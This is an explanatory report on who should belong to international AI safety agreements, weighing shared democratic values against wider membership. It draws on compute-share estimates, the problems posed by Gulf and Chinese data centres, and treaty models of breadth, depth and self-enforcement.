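# Who should belong to AI safety agreements: shared values against wider membership

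## What is the choice between a wide agreement and a like-minded one?

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between governments to lower the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on essential services or the loss of human control over AI systems. Most existing agreements are political statements that are not legally binding. Plans for international rules on AI hardware were still conceptual or in early negotiations in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

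Governments that want firmer rules must decide whom to include. They can begin with like-minded states, the diplomatic term for governments that share political values, usually allied democracies. These states already share common ground on human rights and accountable government, but the group leaves out China, the closest competitor to the United States in AI. Or they can seek a wider membership, which puts more of the world's AI industry under the rules but also brings in governments that censor the press and jail their critics. In this report, *breadth* means how much an agreement covers, and *value fidelity* means how closely its text and its members' conduct follow its founders' norms, such as human rights and democratic accountability.

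### Kinds of agreement

How much membership matters depends on what the members promise. The least demanding promise is a declaration, a joint statement of view or intention that nobody verifies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one example. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the statement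 had almost no *depth*, which is how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise do.

Shared testing takes more work, because governments have to examine AI models for dangerous abilities, compare methods and share their findings. Several governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this purpose in November 2024, without China. MacCarthy and Schonander would like American and Chinese experts to exchange testing methods too, but as an ongoing conversation in which neither side agrees to restrain itself in return for the other doing the same.

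Under an incident-warning agreement, governments tell one another when an AI system has gone wrong in a way that could spread or that a rival could mistake for an attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China discussed a notification system in September 2026 for AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. China's one-page statement had few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

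Limits on training are a much heavier commitment, since they stop developers from building systems they could otherwise build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of an agreement to impose such limits. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more able than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and every other country would come under pressure to join.

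Finally, in joint development, governments pool money and chips to build advanced AI together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the plan. This order makes sense for joint development because the partners see each other's secrets.

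Negotiators can try to keep politics out of any of these agreements. A safety-only agreement is limited to dangers every party wants to avoid and leaves out rights, censorship and forms of government. There is some overlap to build on. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that Californian law and Chinese frameworks both call for reports of serious incidents, and that a company in the United Arab Emirates has adopted comparable practices. The opposite approach is *linkage*, which makes progress on one issue depend on conduct in another, such as arms limits in return for better treatment of dissidents. MacCarthy and Schonander reject linkage even within technology policy, and would keep the dispute over American chip exports out of the safety talks.

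### Frontier models and compute

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numerical settings until the program performs well on large amounts of data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a frontier developer is an organisation able to train models at or near that level. In 2024, Belfield thought rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies.

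Those companies need enormous amounts of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the compute behind a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many, to train GPT-4, according to Belfield. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

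Compute is a rough stand-in for dangerous abilities that regulators can measure before a model is trained. Regulating the abilities themselves would be more direct, but Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, by which time someone may have stolen it or put it to use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is convenient to regulate. Thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can easily take back a published algorithm. Regulators can count arithmetic steps. Very few firms make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic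 chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Belfield notes that each controlled item in nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require approval and monitoring, and those below 10²² have no conditions. To make this enforceable, anyone who holds more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep them in a monitored facility.

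All of this depends on *verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep their commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to hold back their own AI if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same, because holding back alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mechanisms such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Compute is also becoming a less reliable measure of danger. Better algorithms make models more capable with the same amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers have also made large gains by letting models compute for longer before they answer, which a cap on training compute does not limit.

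Membership affects how well inspectors can detect violations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips is about six hundred times the draft agreement's limit of 16. To find smaller sites, inspectors would have to use sales records, power bills, surprise visits and whistleblowers. Most of these methods require help from the government of the country where the chips are, which it has no duty to give if it is outside the agreement.

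### Three measures of breadth

An agreement can be "broad" in the number of its member states, in its *compute coverage* (the share of the world's AI compute that its rules reach) or in the range of political values among its members. An agreement can be broad in one of these senses without being broad in the others. A deal between the United States and China would have only two members, too few to be multilateral under the usual definition, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes as coordination among three or more states. But it would cover the two countries where most frontier development happens, and their political systems are about as far apart as any.

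The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, is close to the reverse. Twenty-nine countries agreed to found it in July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names six of them: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. None of the six is home to a frontier developer. Countries like these increase the membership considerably but add little computing power.

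A third combination is possible because the supply of chips is much more concentrated than their use. The firms that Koopmanschap and Barten name are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, all of them democracies. A small like-minded group could therefore control new chips far beyond its borders, though it would have less control over chips already sold or those China makes for itself.

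Membership can also change. Natorski finds that new AI frameworks have tended to start with a few like-minded countries, which then bring in others case by case. The American declaration on responsible military use of AI had 47 endorsing states in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in 2023, was an exception because China was among its original signatories. Joining an existing agreement is called *accession*, and current members often set conditions for it.

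### What value fidelity protects

Someone who objects on grounds of values to admitting a government may have any of several worries, and they call for different remedies.

Widening an agreement's membership could weaken its wording on rights. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, is based on the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative emphasizes respect for national sovereignty and each country's own laws. A text that both camps could sign would probably cover rights less fully than the European convention does, and later negotiators might treat the weaker wording as the new norm.

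Founders may also want proof of good behaviour before a government joins, since it could sign admirable commitments and go on as before. They may fear that monitoring chips and AI research under the agreement will give members new power to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the current AI race creates more.

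Membership also brings standing, because it lets a government show its citizens and other states that the leading powers treat it as a responsible partner. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the initial members of the council that governs the agreement. That would give China a great deal of standing even if no clause touched on rights, so limiting the text to safety can address the worry about wording but not the worry about standing. But the founders can also lose standing by excluding others. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the authority of democracies as rule-makers depends on others being able to help create the rules.

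Democracies disagree about AI, so a group limited to them would not necessarily share values. According to Natorski, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 because it referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while more than 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed it. The European Union places legal duties on the makers of the most capable models, while the US government encourages developers to release open models and, as of July 2026, put no restrictions on them. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which the US constitution protects, so a clause on hateful output from AI models could split a group of democracies. Brazil, a democracy, is a founder of China's new organisation. At the United Nations, Natorski sees countries grouping themselves more by wealth and region, with developed states gathering first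 around an American resolution on AI and developing states around a Chinese one.

### What a new member brings and what it demands

It is more useful to ask what each candidate state would bring to a particular agreement, and what it would demand in return, than to ask whether breadth or value fidelity matters more in general, because neither is a single quantity.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused training, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. On those rough figures, which come from people who favour a halt, China's membership would add something over a year, and any time beyond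 that depends on everyone else. Restricted activity can move to places or developers outside the agreement, a problem called *leakage*, and this can happen fast. Finke notes that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and recommends that members be free to leave at four months' notice in case an outsider starts to build one.

China's demands would be harder to quantify. The draft gives China half the seats on the governing council at the outset, and lists the loss of the American lead and the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors among the drawbacks. A warning channel provides news of accidents in a rival's AI industry and requires far less, little more than a contact who answers. A joint project would bring in Chinese talent and chips but require sharing secrets. The same government might therefore be worth admitting to one of these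 agreements but not to another.

Poorer states without frontier developers bring little compute, but Ryan points out that many of them are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. They would want to help write the rules, and their cooperation may depend on it. A rival's membership, on the other hand, may not be worth any concessions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can protect its lead with strong export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. Among those who want an agreement, some think democracies should go first, while others think the United States and China should.

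One member's demands can also keep another out. Through TSMC, Taiwan could give an agreement leverage over the supply of nearly all new advanced chips, which is more than most large countries could offer. But China claims the island as its territory and opposes its membership of international bodies as a state. Negotiators who bring China in may therefore have to reach Taiwan's factories indirectly, perhaps through commitments by TSMC itself.

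## How much of the world's computing power would each coalition cover?

An agreement that applied to every AI chip in the United States would cover roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute. Adding its democratic allies would bring the total to perhaps four fifths, and China would add about another tenth. There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts estimate these shares from customs forms, company accounts and satellite images, and each method counts something slightly different.

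### Coverage by location

The newest figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute countries have acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The estimate dates from October 2026 and relies mainly on customs records. These records are informative because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data.

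That leaves about 18% for every other country. Each range below runs from the coalition's share if its other members hold none of this 18% to its share if they hold all of it. "Allied democracies" here means the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan.

| Coalition | Compute acquired since 2022 (customs method, October 2026) | Large clusters in 2025 | Main uncertainty |
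|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | about 72% | about 75% | Chips that move on after import |
| With allied democracies | 72–90%, probably nearer 80% | 75–86% | How the 18% divides |
| Those plus Gulf hosts | 72–90%, slightly above the allied figure | 75–86% | Fast building, war damage |
| All of these plus China | 82–100%, probably around 90% | 89–100% | Smuggling and secrecy in China |

The 2025 figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which gives China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. These are shares of known computing clusters, so the drop from 14% to 10% doesn't mean that China lost ground. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Comparing periods within the customs data is a better guide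 to the trend. The United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, as 何 reports, compared with 72% over the whole period, so its share is still rising.

The allied total is probably closer to 80% than to 90%, because the European figure is low and the 18% also includes India, South-East Asia and the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found no public record of a major operational AI cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

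China's share is the hardest to estimate. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, for example, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a total of about two million. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, the uncertainty about smuggling alone means China's total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million. A central estimate of 10% for China's share would then have a range of 8% to nearly 15%.

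China has only a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but 何 reports that it has about 18% of the AI chips by number, because it relies more on weaker chips. An inspector has to find chips, so leaving China out would put almost one in five of them out of reach.

### Location, ownership and control

Whether an agreement covers a chip depends on whom its rules bind. A chip in the United Arab Emirates may belong to Amazon and be used by a customer in a third country. The Emirati government can send police to the building, and the US government can order Amazon to drop the customer, but neither can necessarily make the customer test its models for dangerous abilities.

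The coverage of rules that require inspections depends on where the computing power is located, as shown in the table. The coverage of rules that require companies to report large training runs or screen their customers depends on who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Total American ownership must be higher, since those five don't include SpaceX. The American-owned share can't be added to the 72% on American soil, because the two figures count mostly the same hardware.

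Rules on developers would cover the chips they use, and use is harder to count than ownership. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, so a duty on chip owners could also reach many of the developers who rent from them. But Epoch AI has also found that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so a large part of the computing power any coalition covered would be doing ordinary commercial work.

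No percentage can measure how much control a coalition has over computing power. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters with where production and operations take place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor local operations alone give a government control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly find that a country hosting data centres can tax and inspect them and make their operators obey local data laws, but still depends on foreign suppliers for new chips and on foreign developers for updated models.

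### The Gulf problem

The Gulf monarchies would fail any serious test of democratic values, yet American companies have put data centres there and plan much larger ones. The Carnegie study explains the attraction with a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, in which speed matters most. A year's delay costs an American project about 5.5% of its lifetime value, more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

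The study's ranking was meant to show governments how to attract data centres, but it is also a fair guide to where developers might go to escape a strict agreement. The United States comes second, behind the Emirates. If new rules delayed American projects by a year, it would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. Three of those four are democracies. Allies with few chips today could therefore still matter a great deal to coverage, because their membership would close off some of the most attractive alternatives, though not the Emirates.

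A coalition of democracies could leave the Gulf's data centres outside its rules or relax its membership test. Relaxing the test would be awkward in practice as well as in principle, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that Gulf governments have close ties to China and want to use AI for surveillance and social control. Members would be making an exception for AI, the technology the agreement was meant to govern.

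Governments could avoid part of this choice by binding the companies that own the chips. The US government could require an American company to test models, report incidents and screen customers at its sites abroad as well as at home. That would work for duties a company can carry out by itself. It wouldn't give foreign inspectors the right to enter a site in Abu Dhabi, and it would be little help if the host government seized the chips or trained its own models on them.

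How much this matters depends on how much compute the Gulf has. Today it has only part of the 18% outside the United States and China, so a coalition loses fairly little by excluding it. Electricity supply and war also limit its growth. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 4,300 in the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that they can support the volume of data centres the world will need. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats such attacks as a growing risk, since data centres give a country's adversaries a way to harm it. In the Carnegie model, a prolonged conflict drops the Emirates to sixth place.

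The case for full Gulf membership is therefore weak for now. Under a narrower hosting agreement, Gulf states would get advanced chips in return for allowing inspections. This would give the coalition most of what it needs from them without giving them a say in its rules. It would still confer some standing on those governments, but much less than full membership would.

### What China would add

China would add about ten percentage points of coverage, perhaps as much as all the allied democracies together. Its data centres are small by American standards. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

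Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how its researchers arrived at the Chinese figure. They followed construction in satellite images, used the movement of cooling fans to judge when each building had started operating, and combined this with company disclosures and the known efficiency of Huawei's Ascend chips. By August 2026 the Horinger site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. It had roughly doubled since May, and Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The numbers depend on assumptions, such as that about three quarters of the racks are full, and one site is a poor measure of a whole country. Still, outsiders tracked a Chinese data centre building by building without Beijing's help, though they could not see what the chips were computing. An agreement would need China's consent to check that.

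The chips at Horinger are Chinese, which affects how long foreign suppliers can influence what happens there. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia sales there paused. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and have begun to train new ones.

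### Why a small gap can matter

Danger comes from particular models, and a coalition's share of the world's compute is a bad guide to whether someone outside it could train a dangerous one. This is true even if the coalition has 80% or 90% of the total.

Horinger, for example, has well under 1% of the world's AI compute. Epoch rates it at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At a third of that speed, it could perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in less than five days, and a run of 10²⁶, the scale of the largest in 2025, in about three weeks. It would pass the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in a little over five hours. Real training would be slower, since the chips are in separate buildings and may not reach their rated speed, but even at a tenth of this pace Horinger would pass the limit in about two days.

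If China's two million H100-equivalents were between 10% and 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, then 1% was between 140,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about twice Horinger's compute. A coalition that covered 99% would still leave that much outside.

Any fixed gap in coverage becomes more dangerous as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, a developer with one sixteenth of the necessary compute would have enough in four years without buying more chips. The real rate is uncertain and differs between abilities. Scarcity of compute may also encourage this kind of progress. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry, along with government policy, have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than scale.

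A further problem is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numerical settings so that anyone can download and run them. Training such a model may take a large cluster, but running it takes far less computing power, and its users may be anywhere. A coalition could regulate every chip in its territory, and its citizens could still run a model trained elsewhere. It could forbid its cloud companies to host untested models, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Hugging Face sees rising adoption of open-weight models designed to need little compute, which are the hardest to contain by regulating chips and cloud companies.

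Developers outside an agreement can also rent chips that the agreement covers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. According to Epoch AI, US export rules as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on the purpose and checks against sanctions lists.

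Renting is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because the chips belong to companies that members can regulate. But a coalition has to know who the customers are. In December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. A Malaysian minister said the authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Trade data suggest the same weakness. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. A map of coverage by country would put any smuggled servers in the wrong country.

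### Leverage over new chips

These figures cover only the chips that exist today, and the total is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If a country stopped receiving new chips, its share of the world total would fall by more than half within a year, even if every chip it owned kept working.

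This gives the states that make lithography machines, advanced chips and memory more influence than the coverage table suggests. South Korea, for example, would add almost nothing to a coalition's coverage, but its memory makers could greatly slow an outsider's growth.

Huawei's difficulties show how strong the effect can be. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much usable memory from smugglers as from all its domestic suppliers in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

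A coalition of chip-making democracies could limit how fast the compute outside its rules grows, which partly makes up for leaving China out. It could also offer chips to states that accept inspections. But its control over suppliers would not let it look inside a Chinese data centre or undo the training of a model that already exists. American chipmakers also depend on China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to them originate in China, which also has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. A rupture would therefore harm the United States and its allies, though China would lose more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

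The supplier states also have to restrict sales that their own companies want to make. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these exports would more than double China's computing power from the end of 2025, which Epoch's smuggling estimate implies was two million H100-equivalents.

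## Does adding members make an agreement weaker?

Adding a member can weaken an agreement if everyone has to follow the same rule, because the existing members may have to relax that rule to get the newcomer to join. If members can accept different limits, the newcomer can take a looser one while the rest keep theirs. Political scientists and economists have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly in relation to trade and pollution. Much of their work also applies to AI, but the answer also depends on whether the danger increases with the combined actions of all developers or comes mainly from the least careful one.

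### Compliance and depth

States keep most of the agreements they sign, usually without any threat of punishment, but this may mean only that the agreements required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem with an analogy in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts, finds very few, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating commitments they expect to break.

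To find out whether adding members weakens a treaty, one has to estimate the treaty's depth. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing what the treaty requires with the situation when governments signed it, or with the trend before then. By that standard, an agreement that frontier developers should publish safety policies would have almost no depth if they all already did so, even if every developer complied.

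Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. The more they agree to cut, the more either can gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation protects cuts only up to about 37%.

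Negotiators who want every state to agree may settle for a shallow agreement. The parties to the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept rising. One remedy would be to admit only states that will rarely be tempted to cheat, so that members can set a higher standard and enforce it. Downs and colleagues thought this might explain why many deep agreements have few members. They wrote that they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

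### Starting with the most committed states

Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three researchers argued that large agreements tend to become deeper if they start small. In their view, founders should begin with the states most willing to cooperate and admit others as they become willing to meet the standard. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours a similar order for AI.

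Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water and must vote on a single pollution limit. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest. Under majority voting, the middle state's preferred limit wins. If all eleven states belong, that is state 6's limit. If only the first five belong, it is state 3's, which is much stricter.

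Voting rules can then help preserve a strict limit set by early members. The 1998 model required a two-thirds majority, or eight votes out of eleven. Suppose the first five states adopt the limit state 3 prefers, the other six join later, and the states' preferences are evenly spaced. States 4 to 11 have enough votes to loosen the limit slightly, to somewhere between the levels that states 4 and 5 prefer. After that, only seven states want it looser. If all eleven had started together, the limit could have been as loose as state 8 prefers, because only seven states would have wanted to tighten it. So the order in which states join can affect the limit even if the final membership is the same.

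The plan's weakness is that the strict limit covers only five states until the other six, which are the heaviest polluters, join. The founders get a deeper agreement, but in the meantime the water may be no cleaner than it would have been under a looser limit on all eleven.

### Different limits for different members

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. In his own model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the bargaining starts again. Members punish a cheater by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

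His main example has five states. Without an agreement, four of them would emit one unit of pollution each and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. If only the first four make an agreement, the proposer cuts its emissions to 0.47 and the other three cut theirs to 0.33 each. The fifth still emits two, so the total is about 3.5. If the fifth state joins, the total falls to about 2.2, even though that state cuts its emissions only to 1.34, a much smaller percentage cut than any other member makes.

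In this model, adding the reluctant fifth state also leads the four original states to emit less, 0.84 between them compared with 1.46. The proposer emits slightly more, and the other three cut their emissions to 0.11. Those three benefit from the fifth state's reduction, so the proposer can demand more of them before they would prefer no deal.

History provides some support. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 pact that later gave way to the World Trade Organization (WTO), had 23 original members and soon admitted India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries. Gilligan finds no sign that the founders worried this would weaken the agreement. The euro's founders, by contrast, set strict conditions for entry because its members share a single money supply, so one inflation-prone country would affect all the others.

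Members of an AI agreement could easily have different duties to report incidents or test models, much as GATT members have different tariff commitments. A cap on training is more like the euro, which all its members share. It is harder to vary because developers could move their largest runs to the country with the highest cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same limit for everyone.

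Gilligan's result is also hard to apply to AI because the states in his model care about their own policy and how much the others pollute, but not about whether a neighbour gets ahead of them. The United States and China worry about falling behind each other, so a looser limit for one would put the other at a disadvantage even if it made both of them safer. American legislators would probably find it very hard to accept a treaty that made their own companies cut back more so that Chinese companies would cut back at all.

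The model also leaves out free riding, where a state benefits from an agreement without contributing to it. In the five-state example, the fifth state would be better off outside the agreement. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal stops the whole agreement. He acknowledges this limitation, since most treaties can take effect without every relevant state.

### Which agreements enforce themselves

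No world court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in it, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving or by breaking the rules. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies such agreements with two models, and in both the agreements achieve little. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) has a version simple enough to work by hand.

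Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that cooperates gives up 2.5 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. No state will cooperate alone, because it would lose a net 1.5 units. If all ten cooperate, each receives 10 units and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

States that sign an agreement decide together whether to cooperate. Two signatories would each receive 2 and give up 2.5, so they do nothing. Three would each receive 3 and give up 2.5, a net gain of 0.5, so they cooperate. The seven outsiders give up nothing and gain 3 each. None of the three will leave, because the remaining two would stop cooperating and the leaver's net gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. No fourth state will join, because its net gain would fall from 3 as an outsider to 1.5 (4 minus 2.5) as a member.

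The stable coalition therefore has three members. All ten states together gain 22.5, less than a third of the 75 they would gain if they all cooperated. In general, if cooperating costs a state *c* and gives every state *b*, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*b* (2.5 here).

Under this formula, all ten states would join if cooperation cost each of them 9.5 instead of 2.5, because if only nine cooperated, each of the nine would lose by it. But each state would gain only 0.5, or 5 in total. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing agreements can include everyone only when the gains from cooperation are small, and that they achieve least when cooperation is most needed.

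The stable number of members depends on the model's assumptions. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, models ten countries choosing how much pollution to prevent. The stable number is again three, and the agreement captures about 12% of the possible gain. With the report's other cost and benefit functions, the stable number ranges from none of the countries to all of them. Karp and Simon later worked out how far costs would have to fall to support a coalition of any given size.

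Real agreements have many more than three members. The average international environmental agreement has 25, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This is consistent with Barrett's theory, which allows large agreements where there is little to gain. The International Plant Protection Convention may be an example. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, it has 81 signatories and is weaker than the regional agreements on the same subject.

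AI differs from these cases in having few important players. Barrett finds that two states can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough and each can see what the other is doing. The pessimistic results come from larger groups, where one state's defection does each of the others so little harm that they would rather keep cooperating than punish it. If the United States and China were the only countries able to train the most dangerous models, an agreement between them would, on this theory, be much easier to sustain than one among ten equal powers. Its prospects would worsen as more countries reached the frontier. The condition that each side can see what the other is doing is also hard to meet with current verification methods.

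### An invented example for AI

Some made-up numbers show how the trade-off might work for AI. Strictness runs from 0, for no restraint, to 1, for the tightest rules anyone proposes. Suppose a founding coalition covers 80% of the world's compute at a strictness of 0.8. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.64. Another state has 15% of compute. It would accept a strictness of at most 0.6, and outside the agreement it would have no restraints. The remaining 5% is unregulated whether or not that state joins, and includes no frontier developer.

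| Arrangement | Score if all compute counts equally | Score if the least restrained frontier developer decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only, at 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Newcomer joins and everyone moves to 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Newcomer joins at 0.6 and founders stay at 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

If all compute counts equally, the founders would do better to admit the newcomer on its own terms than to lower their standard to 0.6. A common standard would be worth accepting only if it were above about 0.67, because 0.67 times 95% is roughly 0.64. The founders could therefore lower their standard by up to about 16% for this member. For a state with 10% of the world's compute, about China's estimated share, the limit would be 11%, and for a state with 1%, it would be close to zero. On this measure, a country with few chips should never be able to negotiate a lower common standard, though it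 may have other grounds for a say.

Separate limits still score higher than exclusion if some developers move to the looser country. The score would fall back to 0.64 only if the founders lost 45 of their 80 percentage points of compute to that country. This calculation understates the risk a little, however, because the developers with the most dangerous projects would have the strongest reason to move.

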